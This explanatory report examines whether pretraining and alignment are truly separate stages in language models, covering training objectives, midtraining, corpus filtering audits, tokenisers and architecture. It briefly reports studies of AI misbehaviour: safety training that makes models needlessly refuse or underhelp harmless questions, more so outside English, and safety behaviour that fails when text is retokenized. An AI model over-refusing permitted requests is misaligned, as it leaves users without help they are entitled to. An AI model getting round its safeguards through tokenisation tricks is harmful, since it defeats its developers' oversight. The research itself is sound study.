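# Whether Pretraining and Alignment Are Separate Stages in Language Models

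## The stages of training and what it means to separate them

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text, given the text so far. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and developers usually describe training them in two stages. In pretraining, the first and longer stage, the network learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing, which produces the base model. Post-training is all the training after that, and it turns the base model into one that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. Alignment training is the part of post-training that developers use to make the model's behaviour fit their stated aims and values.

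People conclude from this two-step description that a model's knowledge comes from the first step and its behavior from the second, or that the second step should have fixed a fault in the model's behavior. These conclusions depend on the steps being separate in some sense, but "separate" can mean four things here, which are easy to confuse. Distinguishing them requires some detail about what happens in each stage.

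### From raw text to a base model

Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers released the data and saved copies of the model from every stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that training the version with 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, took about 47 days for the base model and about nine for post-training, on up to 1,024 graphics processors. Pretraining on 5.5 trillion tokens, largely text from web crawls and academic PDFs, took up most of the 47 days.

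A token is a word or part of a word. Before training starts, a program called a tokeniser cuts all the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which has 128,000 entries for Meta's Llama 3. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) explains that "learning" might be one token or two, "learn" and "-ing". Tokenisers keep most English words whole but split words in other languages into smaller pieces. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example of twelve German words that become 27 tokens.

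The network is nearly always a transformer. It converts each token into a list of numbers, then passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes information from earlier positions into the current one, weighted by a learned measure of relevance. A small feed-forward network then transforms each position separately. After the last layer, the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities.

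Pretraining adjusts the parameters to make the real text more probable. The quantity it lowers, the loss, is

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. Jurafsky and Martin give an example that shows the size of one term. After "So long and thanks for", their model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. If the text in fact continues with "all", this position adds −ln 0.44, or about 0.82, to the loss. If it continues with "that", the position adds about 2.53. A model that had given "all" a probability of 0.6 would have incurred only 0.51.

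To reduce the loss, the training program computes its gradient, which measures how much the loss would change with a small change in each parameter. For the output scores, this means the score of "all" should rise in proportion to 1 − 0.44 = 0.56, and the score of each alternative should fall in proportion to its own probability. An optimiser, usually AdamW, then converts the gradients into changes to the parameters. AdamW keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, divides the first by the square root of the second to set the step, and also pulls every parameter slightly towards zero. A number called the learning rate scales all the steps, and developers often lower it towards the end of a run. According to Zeng and colleagues, AdamW is the default for pretraining, fine-tuning and alignment.

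$L$ has no term for truth, politeness or anyone's wishes. Each token adds one term to the sum, calculated the same way whether the token comes from a chemistry lecture or an abusive forum post.

### From base model to assistant

A base model will often answer a question, since its training text holds plenty of pages on which answers follow questions. It may also continue with three more questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) deals with this by example. Developers collect prompts $x$ together with the responses $y$ they want (for "Where is the capital of the US?", say, "Washington, DC") and train the model further on the pairs:

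$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This is the pretraining loss, and the only formal change is that the sum usually runs over the response and skips the prompt. If the same question and answer had appeared on a web page in the pretraining corpus, that page would have contributed the same terms, plus the terms for the question. *Making the Most of your Model*, a 2024 work on fine-tuning, accordingly describes instruction fine-tuning as "ordinary LM training" on pairs of instructions and responses, and the lecture slides in SFUNatLangLab's *Post-training* (2026) label both stages "LM objective". The stages differ in their data. The fine-tuning dataset is far smaller, people chose or wrote its examples as models of good conduct, and a chat format marks which words belong to the user and which to the assistant.

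Demonstrations carry no information about which answers are worse. Preference optimisation supplies it with pairs of responses to one prompt. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, a student asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. The preferred response, $y_w$, drafts a polite apology with an explanation, and the rejected one, $y_l$, tells the student to say they were busy. The standard way to model such judgements, the Bradley–Terry model, supposes that each response has a reward $r$ and that

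$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal rewards give even odds, and a gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a separate reward model to many human comparisons. They then let the language model $\pi$ write its own responses and adjust it to maximise

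$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right].$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this step, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the model is penalized for moving away from it. Without that second term, the model could start producing strange text that happens to score well. In theory, the exact solution is $\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, which is the starting model with each response reweighted by its reward.

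Direct preference optimisation (DPO) comes from solving that formula for $r$. The reward equals $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant that depends only on the prompt, and the constant cancels when one subtracts the reward of $y_l$ from that of $y_w$. Substituting into the Bradley–Terry model leaves a loss with no reward model in it:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

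*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes these methods as taking gradient steps directly on the preference data. Their loss compares a preferred response with a rejected one, so it can fall because the rejected response has become less likely, even if the preferred one has not become more likely. The next-token loss can fall only if the training text becomes more likely.

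For mathematics and programming, a program can often replace human judges. It checks whether the final number is right or whether the code passes its tests, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. The objective is the expected reward, $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)]$, sometimes with the same penalty for moving away from the starting model. *OctoThinker* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical arrangement. The model writes sixteen attempts at each maths problem, and an algorithm called GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If four attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt is 0.75 above it and each wrong one is 0.25 below. GRPO divides these gaps by the group's standard deviation, then makes the above-average attempts more probable and the others less probable. If all sixteen fail, every gap is zero and the problem gives no signal, so this training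 needs a starting model that sometimes succeeds.

Olmo 3 Think, the version that writes out its reasoning before answering, went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. This order is not required, since the same team trained another version, Olmo 3 RL-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

### Midtraining and its uncertain edges

Between pretraining and SFT, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 went through two shorter phases. The first, which Ettinger and colleagues call midtraining, used 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering. The second also used 100 billion tokens, including many long documents. The objective in midtraining was still next-token prediction, but the team deliberately added instruction data and written-out reasoning to prepare the model for post-training.

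Wang and colleagues relay a report that the term "mid-training" first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024, but it is a little older. *Blog post of April2024*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes an OpenAI post that already mentions "domain-specific mid-training" for the legal software company Harvey. The practice came before any fixed name. Some developers added a "cool-down" at the end of pretraining and others added a step during post-training, according to IBM Research's *How an extra training step can unlock AI’s reasoning power*.

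Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, say that midtraining "lacks a standard definition". Published accounts disagree, for example, about where the phase falls in training. Ettinger and colleagues count it as part of making the base model. At NVIDIA, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026), in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, start it from a base model that is already complete. They would put it before the last phase of long-context training, but another NVIDIA document from the same month, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), puts it after the long-context phase. Mo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Mid-Training of Large Language Models*, treat long-context training as a component of midtraining. By their definition, DeepSeek-V3 had a midtraining stage because its developers trained it on longer documents, although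 it had no separate phase of refined data.

Midtraining can't be identified by its learning rate either. *ReMiT* (2026) associates it with a rapid fall in the learning rate to nearly zero, which is why some people call the phase annealing, but Singhal and colleagues hold the rate constant after a short warm-up. Writers also disagree about whether midtraining is the same as continued pretraining, in which a finished model is trained on text from one field. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats the two terms as synonyms. Liu and colleagues distinguish them by the data mixture, with midtraining retaining some general text and continued pretraining being the limiting case with none. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) draws the same distinction and adds that midtraining continues from pretraining's learning rate.

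Midtraining can also be hard to tell from SFT. In an exercise in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), students build a midtraining stage by running the SFT program on knowledge and arithmetic questions, then run it again on conversations for SFT proper. The two stages differ only in their datasets. *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes an intermediate stage that uses reinforcement learning, so midtraining would no longer be defined by next-token prediction either.

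Most of these usages describe a phase between pretraining and post-training that continues next-token prediction on a smaller, more carefully selected body of text, often including instructions. Because the phase is loosely defined, a model that its developers release as "base" may already have trained on thousands of model answers. Comparing the "base" and "aligned" versions therefore does not always mean comparing a model without such training to one with it.

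### Where the separation claim comes from

Pretraining followed by fine-tuning is older than chat assistants. Aalto University's *Pre-training and Fine-tuning*, a page of course material, traces it to ULMFiT, GPT-1 and BERT, which researchers in 2018 pretrained on text and then adapted to tasks such as classification. InstructGPT made alignment a purpose of fine-tuning. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) argued that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely, and they called the first objective "misaligned". They took OpenAI's finished GPT-3 and applied supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, trained a reward model on rankings of outputs for 33,000 prompts, and then used reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts.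 About 40 contractors supplied the human judgements.

Teaching material has repeated this two-stage picture since. Hashimoto's slides, *LLMs Pretraining + Posttraining*, read "Step 1: Pretrain" and "Step 2: Finetune". Jurafsky and Martin give pretraining and post-training a chapter each. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) says that the pretraining objective puts "statistical mimicry" ahead of verifiable fact, and concludes that models need specialised alignment afterwards. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) considers whether good enough pretraining data could make a separate alignment phase unnecessary, and concludes that for now it could not. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), however, has three stages, with fine-tuning and alignment listed separately, and the Aalto page says that adaptation may take several stages. Wolfe (2026),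 in *Notes on Midtraining*, describes the two-stage scheme in the past tense.

The division is also practical for developers. Pretraining is so expensive that it makes sense to do it once and fine-tune the result many times. Dividing development into stages also lets companies split the work between teams. Raffel (2025), in *The Five Camps of Language Model Development*, thinks that many leading models come from semi-isolated teams, each responsible for one part, such as the pretraining data or the post-training. But as to whether the development of the models themselves really separates into independent parts like this, Raffel's answer is "probably not".

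InstructGPT, the model that made "pretrain, then align" standard, included some pretraining in its alignment stage. During reinforcement learning, Ouyang and colleagues added a third term to the objective, $\gamma\, \mathbb{E}[\log \pi(x)]$, with $x$ drawn from the pretraining text, to stop the model from getting worse at standard language tasks. They use the name InstructGPT for the version trained with this term unless they say otherwise.

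### Four senses of "separate"

The separation claim holds that pretraining and alignment are distinct stages. In its plainest sense, it means that one ends before the other begins. A run would count against this if the two kinds of training overlapped, with model answers in the text before the boundary or pretraining text in the updates after it. As discussed earlier, Olmo 3's midtraining is an example of the first and InstructGPT of the second. Calling every change of dataset a new stage would always preserve the claim in this sense, but the claim would then be true of almost any run and would not identify where alignment began.

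Pretraining and post-training are not separate in method, because that would require different objectives and SFT uses the same loss function as pretraining. Preference optimisation and reinforcement learning do have their own objectives, so the method does change, but within post-training, after SFT. Some post-training techniques are also used earlier. Singhal and colleagues format the agent transcripts in their midtraining data as chats and exclude tool outputs from the loss, much as they do in SFT, whereas pretraining typically includes every token in the loss.

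In the third sense, the stages are separate because no human values or aims enter the first one. This is plausible because the next-token loss contains no term for anyone's approval and, as Aalto University explains, the text supplies its own correct answers, so nobody has to label anything. But people still select the training text, which always involves some judgement. If any judgement counts as a human aim, the claim is false from the start. A claim more worth testing is that developers do not choose pretraining text in order to shape how the model will behave. A filter or a set of added documents whose stated purpose is to shape the model's later behaviour would be evidence against this.

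Alignment midtraining has the training objective and data format of pretraining but the purpose of alignment, so classifying it by method gives a different result from classifying it by purpose. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) defines it as training a base model, generally before SFT, on documents that are written in the style of pretraining text and contain material relevant to alignment. These documents have no user and assistant turns.

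Most claims about where a behaviour came from assume that the stages are separate in effect, meaning that what each stage contributes does not depend on what happened in the other. Suppose, with invented figures, that base model A gives harmful answers to 40% of some test prompts and base model B to 60%. Both then receive the same alignment training, which brings A down to 10%. If the stages are separate in effect, the training should also take 30 points off B and leave it at 30%. If B ends at 50%, the training lowered its rate by only 10 points. This is an interaction, which means the effect of one stage depends on what developers did in the other. Detecting one requires at least two base models given the same alignment training, so comparing a single model before and after alignment cannot reveal it.

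It also needs a scale. In the ideal solution for RLHF above, the reward multiplies the odds between two responses by the same factor whatever the starting model. With a reward gap of 2 and $\beta = 1$, that factor is about 7.4. A model that chose the better of two responses half the time will now choose it 88% of the time, and a model that chose it 1% of the time will reach about 7%. The two stages are perfectly separate when the effect is measured in odds, but in percentage points, which is how most people read a safety test, the same training raised one model's rate by 38 points and the other's by 6. Real training is further from separate than this, because it does not reach the ideal solution and because the responses that people rank usually come from the model under training, which makes the reward model depend on the starting point too. A reversal, where the same alignment training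 makes one base model behave better and another worse, will appear on any sensible scale.

Later stages start from the weights of earlier ones, but that does not settle whether the stages are separate in effect. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) writes a finished model as $M_{\text{post}}[M_{\text{mid}}[M_{\text{pre}}[M_{\text{rand}}]]]$, where each stage acts on the output of the one before, beginning with a random network. Stages nested this way could still each add a fixed amount. However, the same formula selects the options for all three stages jointly, by the final model's score. If the contributions added up, a developer could choose the best option for each stage alone and lose nothing. Separation in effect also does not determine which stage contributes more, or what each contributes. The hypothesis that alignment teaches only style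 is a further claim about the kind of contribution alignment makes.

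## Human choices in building the pretraining corpus

Whether values separate pretraining from alignment depends on why developers choose their pretraining text. Several open projects publish their pipelines in enough detail for others to check, and researchers have audited the filters such pipelines use.

### From open datasets to a training mixture

Marin is a project that develops language models in public. In *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining*, Held (2026) describes how the Marin team assembled the corpus for a recent large run. The team began with 152 open datasets containing 18.71 billion documents and 25.25 trillion tokens. A handful of organisations, including the Allen Institute for AI, NVIDIA and Hugging Face, had produced most of this data, largely from public crawls of the web. Many of the smaller datasets are more specialised, containing material such as mathematics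 problems with solutions or transcripts of AI agents at work. The team takes only datasets whose licences are broadly permissive or whose creators explicitly allow model training.

Removing duplicates then cut 2.33 billion documents and 2.13 trillion tokens, about 8% of the total, so a text that a thousand websites copied no longer counts a thousand times. The team can still choose to repeat documents later, and Held considers some worth repeating many times for the skills and knowledge in them. How often the model sees a text therefore depends more on how valuable the team thinks it is than on how often it appears on the web.

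The team also deleted every document that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark, a set of test questions that developers use to compare models. A model that had already seen the answers would score too well. This removed only 13.66 billion tokens, but benchmarks play a much larger role at the end.

To prepare for that, software sorted the remaining documents in two ways. An embedding model grouped them into 40 topics by turning each document into a list of numbers, with similar documents close together. A separate scorer put each document into one of five quality bands, with different thresholds for code, prose and mathematics. Together, the topics and bands formed 200 buckets. The team then trained just over 1,000 small models on different mixtures of the buckets and tested them on benchmarks. It fitted a regression to the results to predict benchmark performance from the mixture, and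 used this to guide the final mixture weights.

Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, explain the same kind of procedure in more detail. They developed it for Olmo 3. If $w_i$ is the share of training tokens that comes from bucket $i$, the problem is

$$w^* = \arg\min_{w} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} f_j(\theta_w), \qquad \theta_w = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_i w_i\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_i}\big[-\log p_\theta(x)\big].$$

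Here $D_i$ is the text in bucket $i$, $\theta_w$ is the set of parameters that pretraining on mixture $w$ produces, and $f_j$ measures how badly the resulting model does on task $j$, in bits per byte of the correct answer. If the answer is "Paris", which is five bytes long, a model that gives it a probability of 1/32 scores 5 bits, or 1 bit per byte. A model that gives it a probability of 1/4 scores 2 bits, or 0.4 bits per byte.

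Nobody can solve this directly, because every candidate $w$ would need its own full training run. Researchers instead train small models on some of the mixtures and use the regression to estimate results for the mixtures in between. Chen and colleagues tested whether small models can substitute for large ones by training models of different sizes on the same mixtures. Rankings of the mixtures from models with 15 million parameters or more were similar to those from models with a billion (a rank correlation above 0.89), while rankings from models with one million were less reliable. In a test with 64 buckets, a model trained on their best mixture needed a third of the training steps to match the final performance of one trained on the data's natural proportions.

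The formula for $\theta_w$ is the ordinary pretraining loss and contains no preference, but the average of the $f_j$ does, because somebody chose what to average. Chen and colleagues average over 52 tasks in mathematics, code and commonsense question answering. They count the parts of some benchmarks as separate tasks, so a benchmark with many parts has more influence on the mixture than a benchmark with one. Other abilities, such as poetry, tact and knowledge of local history, affect the result only if they help with the 52 tasks.

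### What a quality classifier measures

Pipelines differ most in how they score quality. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes the standard method. Developers pick a small set of documents they consider good, train a classifier to distinguish these from general web text, score every document with it, and keep the top fraction.

OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 was an early example. Its good documents were Wikipedia articles, books and web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and its contrast was a random sample of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The classifier was a logistic regression, which computes

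$$P(\text{high quality} \mid d) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_k a_k\, c_k(d)\Big),$$

where $c_k(d)$ reflects how often word or phrase $k$ occurs in document $d$. Training raises the weight $a_k$ of phrases that are commoner in the reference texts and lowers it for phrases that are commoner in the crawl. The score is therefore a measure of resemblance to Wikipedia, books and popular links. Whether that amounts to quality depends on the person who chose them.

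Newer filters replace the reference texts with other judgements. For FineWeb-Edu, a large web dataset from Hugging Face, a language model used written criteria to grade sample pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. A much smaller model then learned to imitate those grades so that it could process the whole crawl, and a typical filter keeps pages that score 3 or more. The classifier behind DCLM, another large web dataset, learned from high-scoring posts on the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five and from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of synthetic instruction data. The kind of data developers use for supervised fine-tuning therefore helped define good pretraining text.

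The DCLM team chose those examples by testing candidates against benchmarks, according to *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a paper from Apple. The paper argues that every method of selecting data has a target, usually an implicit one, because researchers keep whichever filter raises their scores. The Apple team made the target explicit. They ranked web documents by their similarity to benchmark training questions and trained more than 500 models to compare methods. Their selection needed about half as much computation as DCLM's to reach the same accuracy. Models did best on the benchmarks the team had targeted, but lost some broader ability.

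Filters with different targets produce models with different strengths. *SmolLM2* (2025) compared models trained on 350 billion tokens of either FineWeb-Edu or DCLM. Those trained on FineWeb-Edu scored higher on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, and on two other educational tests, while those trained on DCLM did better on two tests of everyday reasoning. *Organize the Web* (2025) partly explains this difference. The FineWeb-Edu filter favours much the same subjects as a data mixture optimised for MMLU, and copying only the filter's balance of topics and formats preserves up to 84% of the gain from filtering.

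Filters can also favour benchmark questions. *Gaperon* (2025) inserted such questions into a web corpus and ranked all the documents with four classifiers. The DCLM classifier ranked the questions so highly that keeping only the top 5% of documents would make a leaked question about 20 times as common in the training data.

### Whose writing passes

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues studied whose writing scores well on GPT-3's quality filter. They rebuilt the filter from its published description and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers, which they could match to census data by location. Among opinion pieces, an article wholly about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than one about food, other features being equal. Using "I" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points.

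A regression on 968 of the schools found modest links between higher average scores and urban location, educated adults, expensive homes and larger schools. A 17-percentage-point rise in the share of adults with degrees or a doubling of home values went with a 1-point rise in score. A school in a fully urban county would score about 7 points above an otherwise similar school in a fully rural one. Together, the factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools. The sample covered only schools that used one website template.

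The scores also had little to do with other standards of good writing. News sites that fact-checkers rated unreliable scored no differently from reliable ones. For essays from an English proficiency exam, the scores were tied far more closely to the exam question than to the examiner's mark. Pulitzer-winning poetry and drama scored lower than fan fiction.

Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, extended the question to 10.3 million websites. They used each site's "about" page to find out who ran it, then ran another page from the site through ten filters for quality or for English. Removing the tenth of pages that a replica of the GPT-3 filter scored lowest eliminated 33% of home inspectors' pages and 24% of estate agents' pages. Keeping only the highest-scoring tenth retained 38% of news correspondents' pages. If the scores were unrelated to occupation, each figure would be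 about 10%. One English detector was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages associated with Eastern Asia as pages associated with Northern Europe, although all the pages had already passed another English check.

Some of the results were unexpected. Nearly every filter scored individuals' pages above those of organisations, and a country's economic output was not significantly related to the scores of its pages. A site's topic usually affected the quality classifiers' scores more than who ran it or where. Much of the social skew therefore arises indirectly, because people in different occupations write about different topics.

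These studies cover filters from 2020 to 2023. Audits of later filters find related problems, though the evidence is more mixed. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 corpora for African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar. Their detector classified 0.18% of documents as African American Language in RedPajama-v2, which has had little filtering, and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu. They also tested 16 automated filters, and 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than the mainstream English associated with white Americans. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as reference text, so a formal reference does not always disadvantage a dialect.

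The detector was unreliable, however. Native speakers checked texts from another corpus that it had labeled as the dialect with at least 80% confidence, and they found identifiable features of the dialect in fewer than a third. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or names of rappers, which a filter is meant to remove. The true gap between the two varieties could be larger or smaller than the measured one.

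Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested whether the newer classifiers respond to content or style. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and scores from two NVIDIA classifiers rose more. With a threshold of 3, about 5% to 7% of documents, depending on the classifier, were rejected before the rewrite but accepted after it. Part of the problem is that the classifiers learned from grades given by a language model. On 100 documents chosen from those whose scores had changed most, human raters following the same criteria gave scores 0.77 points lower than the grading model did.

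### How much the choice of text matters

These choices have large effects on test scores, at least in small models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models using different combinations of public corpora and published recipes (architecture, optimiser and training settings) from 2019 to 2025. With $10^{19}$ arithmetic operations per run, the newer data gave a 12.0-fold gain in compute efficiency, which means reaching the same score with a twelfth of the computation. The newer recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain.

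The 2019 corpus held about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to. The corpora of 2025 come from far larger crawls and use more sophisticated filters, including classifiers trained to predict which text will improve a model's performance. Since Patel and Han measured progress on ten benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, some of the 12-fold gain probably reflects curators getting better at choosing text that raises scores on such benchmarks. This is unlikely to explain all of the gain, because when the Apple team selected text to resemble 39 other benchmarks, their models still matched or beat the DCLM baseline on the ten they used for evaluation.

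The comparison may not hold for the largest models. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, pretraining the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about $10^{24}$ operations, a hundred thousand times the budget in these experiments. Patel and Han suspect that a large model has enough capacity to learn from mediocre text too, and so gains less from careful selection. The Apple results support this, since the best share of text to retain rises from 3% at $10^{20}$ operations to a projected 30% at $10^{23}$. Many improvements to model recipes also matter mainly because they make very large runs possible, and that benefit does not appear in small runs.

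### Selecting for skill and selecting for values

A developer who picks text to raise exam scores is aiming for competence. Alignment training instead rewards a model for conduct, such as declining a dangerous request or admitting a mistake, and none of the 52 *Olmix* tasks tests for that. Changing the mixture only alters how often each kind of text appears, without adding a reward for conduct to the loss.

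The audits indirectly support this defence, because quality filters would be poor tools for moral training. The GPT-3 filter did not favour reliable news, and *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) reports that most harmful content stays in the data after quality filtering. A corpus can also lean in one direction without anyone intending it. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports that a classifier labelled 4.2% of documents left-leaning and 1.5% right-leaning in a sample of the pretraining data for OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. Those figures cannot show that anyone chose the documents for their politics.

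But skill and conduct are not always easy to tell apart in text. Explain Like I'm Five is a forum where people patiently explain things to strangers, and instruction data shows someone doing as asked. The DCLM team chose both because they raised benchmark scores, but a filter that selects for such writing also selects for a helpful manner, which is one of the things post-training is supposed to supply. Developers also deliberately remove toxic or hazardous text, and those filters can be skewed too. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) found in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* that a list of sexual terms used to filter pretraining text flagged mentions of transgender people more often than mentions of cisgender people, although a list of slurs did the reverse.

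Human aims therefore do enter pretraining, and developers do consider what the model will do when they choose its text. But in their published accounts, the Marin and Olmo 3 teams say they weight their data to improve benchmark performance, and neither describes choosing the weights to make a model honest or kind. Nothing in the method prevents this. If a team added a test of honesty to the tasks it averages, the same regression would shift the mixture towards text that made honest answers more likely.

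## Effects of tokenisation, architecture and optimisation on later alignment

The tokeniser, network design and learning-rate schedule seem to be the most purely technical parts of pretraining. To test whether these choices affect alignment, researchers would need to give the same later training to base models that differ in only one of them. Few experiments do this, and those that do mostly measure knowledge and instruction-following rather than conduct, such as whether a model refuses dangerous requests.

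### How a tokeniser divides text

Here are two ways to split the sentence "We'll walk 1250 dogs":

- We / 'll / walk / 125 / 0 / dogs
- We'll / walk / 1 / 2 / 5 / 0 / dog / s

The sentence is invented, but real tokenisers follow such rules. GPT-2's tokeniser always separates contractions, GPT-4's groups digits in threes, and some others make each digit a separate token (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, *TokSuite*, 2025). Splitting "dogs" into "dog" and "s" lets a model reuse what it has learned about "dog", but it then has to combine that with the plural ending.

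Developers build a tokeniser's vocabulary from a sample of text before pretraining starts. In byte-pair encoding, a common method, a program starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair until the vocabulary reaches a set size. English usually dominates the sample, so tokenisers split other languages into smaller pieces. When the program starts from bytes, some scripts also begin with more pieces per character, since a Bengali character takes three bytes and an English letter takes one.

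*Inherited Weights* (2026) defines a language's "premium" as the number of tokens a text needs in that language divided by the number it needs in English. At a premium of 2, users who pay by the token pay twice as much for the same text, and only half as much content fits into the model's context window, the most text it can process at once. Roy, Roy and Patel (2026), in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, found a premium of 1.56 for Bengali with GPT-4o's tokeniser, which reduces a window of 128,000 tokens to the equivalent of 82,000. With Qwen2.5's and Mistral's tokenisers, the premium was 4.5, which would reduce the same window to about 28,000. Larger vocabularies leave more room for languages other than English, and *Tokka-Bench* (2026) lists sizes from about 50,000 entries for GPT-2 to 262,000 for Gemma 3.

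The tokeniser also affects how much text a model is trained on. Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen models of about a billion parameters that differed only in their tokenisers. Each processed about 100 billion tokens, but this amounted to 100 gigabytes of text with a byte-level tokeniser and 471 with Gemma 2's. Even so, the byte-level model was substantially more robust than models with standard tokenisers to misspellings and similar changes in test questions.

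*Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut, 2026) compared 54 tokenisers in models with 1.27 billion parameters, each trained on 9.2 billion tokens. In all 31 languages, changing the tokeniser affected how well the model predicted text more than changing the random seed did. The differences tended to be larger for languages with less training text (a rank correlation of −0.52). Leaving a language out of the tokeniser's training sample made predictions worse in every language studied. Giving languages with little text a larger share of that sample also made predictions worse in those languages.

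All these models are base models, so the results cover only pretraining and do not show whether the tokeniser changes the effect of later alignment training. Altıntaş and colleagues have released their fourteen models, so researchers could test this directly by giving all of them the same alignment training.

Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026) report in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* that safety-trained behaviour can fail to carry over when the same text is split into tokens differently.

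Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, studied the side effects of safety training in English and five other languages. They gave harmless but sensitive-sounding questions to four models with 27 to 72 billion parameters, and to versions of those models without the safety behaviour. Another model judged which answer was more helpful. In most cases, it chose the answer from the version without the safety behaviour more often in the other languages than in English, so safety training reduced helpfulness more in those languages. Tokenisation may contribute to this gap, but Yoon and colleagues did not vary the tokeniser, and languages also differ in how much pretraining text and safety training they receive.

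### Canon layers and missing skills

In a standard transformer, information moves between positions only through attention, even when a token needs only the word just before it. Canon layers add a cheap direct route. If $h_t$ is the list of numbers that represents token $t$, a Canon layer computes

$$h'_t = h_t + \sum_{k=0}^{3} w_k \odot h_{t-k},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry and the model learns the weights $w$ in training. Each token therefore receives a weighted copy of itself and its three predecessors. These layers increase the number of parameters by less than 0.2%.

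Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, compared architectures by pretraining 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on one or two trillion tokens. Among the 8-billion-parameter models trained on a trillion tokens, a Llama-style transformer scored 60.6 on MMLU, and a version with Canon layers and a matching change to its position encoding scored 62.4. The Canon version needed about 30% fewer tokens to reach the Llama-style model's final score.

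Some skills differed far more than these scores did. One test scattered five people's birth years through unrelated text and asked for the first person's. With 4,000 tokens of unrelated text, the transformer with 1.3 billion parameters was right 39.8% of the time without Canon layers and 93.1% with them. Allen-Zhu also tested linear models, which replace attention with a running memory of fixed size. One with 8 billion parameters averaged 67.9 on 13 benchmarks, slightly above a Canon transformer's 67.1. But with 2,000 tokens of unrelated text, it recalled the right year only 68.2% of the time, against 98.2% for the transformer. Base models with similar benchmark scores can therefore start later training with very different skills.

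A harder test required two steps, such as working out Bob's birth year from the facts that Ann was born in 1987 and Bob was born in the same year as Ann. Guessing among three possible years gives 33.3% accuracy. Only the transformers with 8 billion parameters did clearly better, at about 50%, and they lost most of that advantage when the test included 500 tokens of unrelated text.

Allen-Zhu argues that a short period of post-training cannot easily add such missing skills, and recommends including reasoning examples from early in pretraining. The 64 runs do not test this, because they stop at the base model. The argument rests on Allen-Zhu's earlier controlled experiments. In one, a model pretrained only on error-free maths solutions had not learned to correct mistakes. Training a small set of added parameters did not teach it to do so, and neither did training the whole model, unless that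 training went on for about as long as pretraining.

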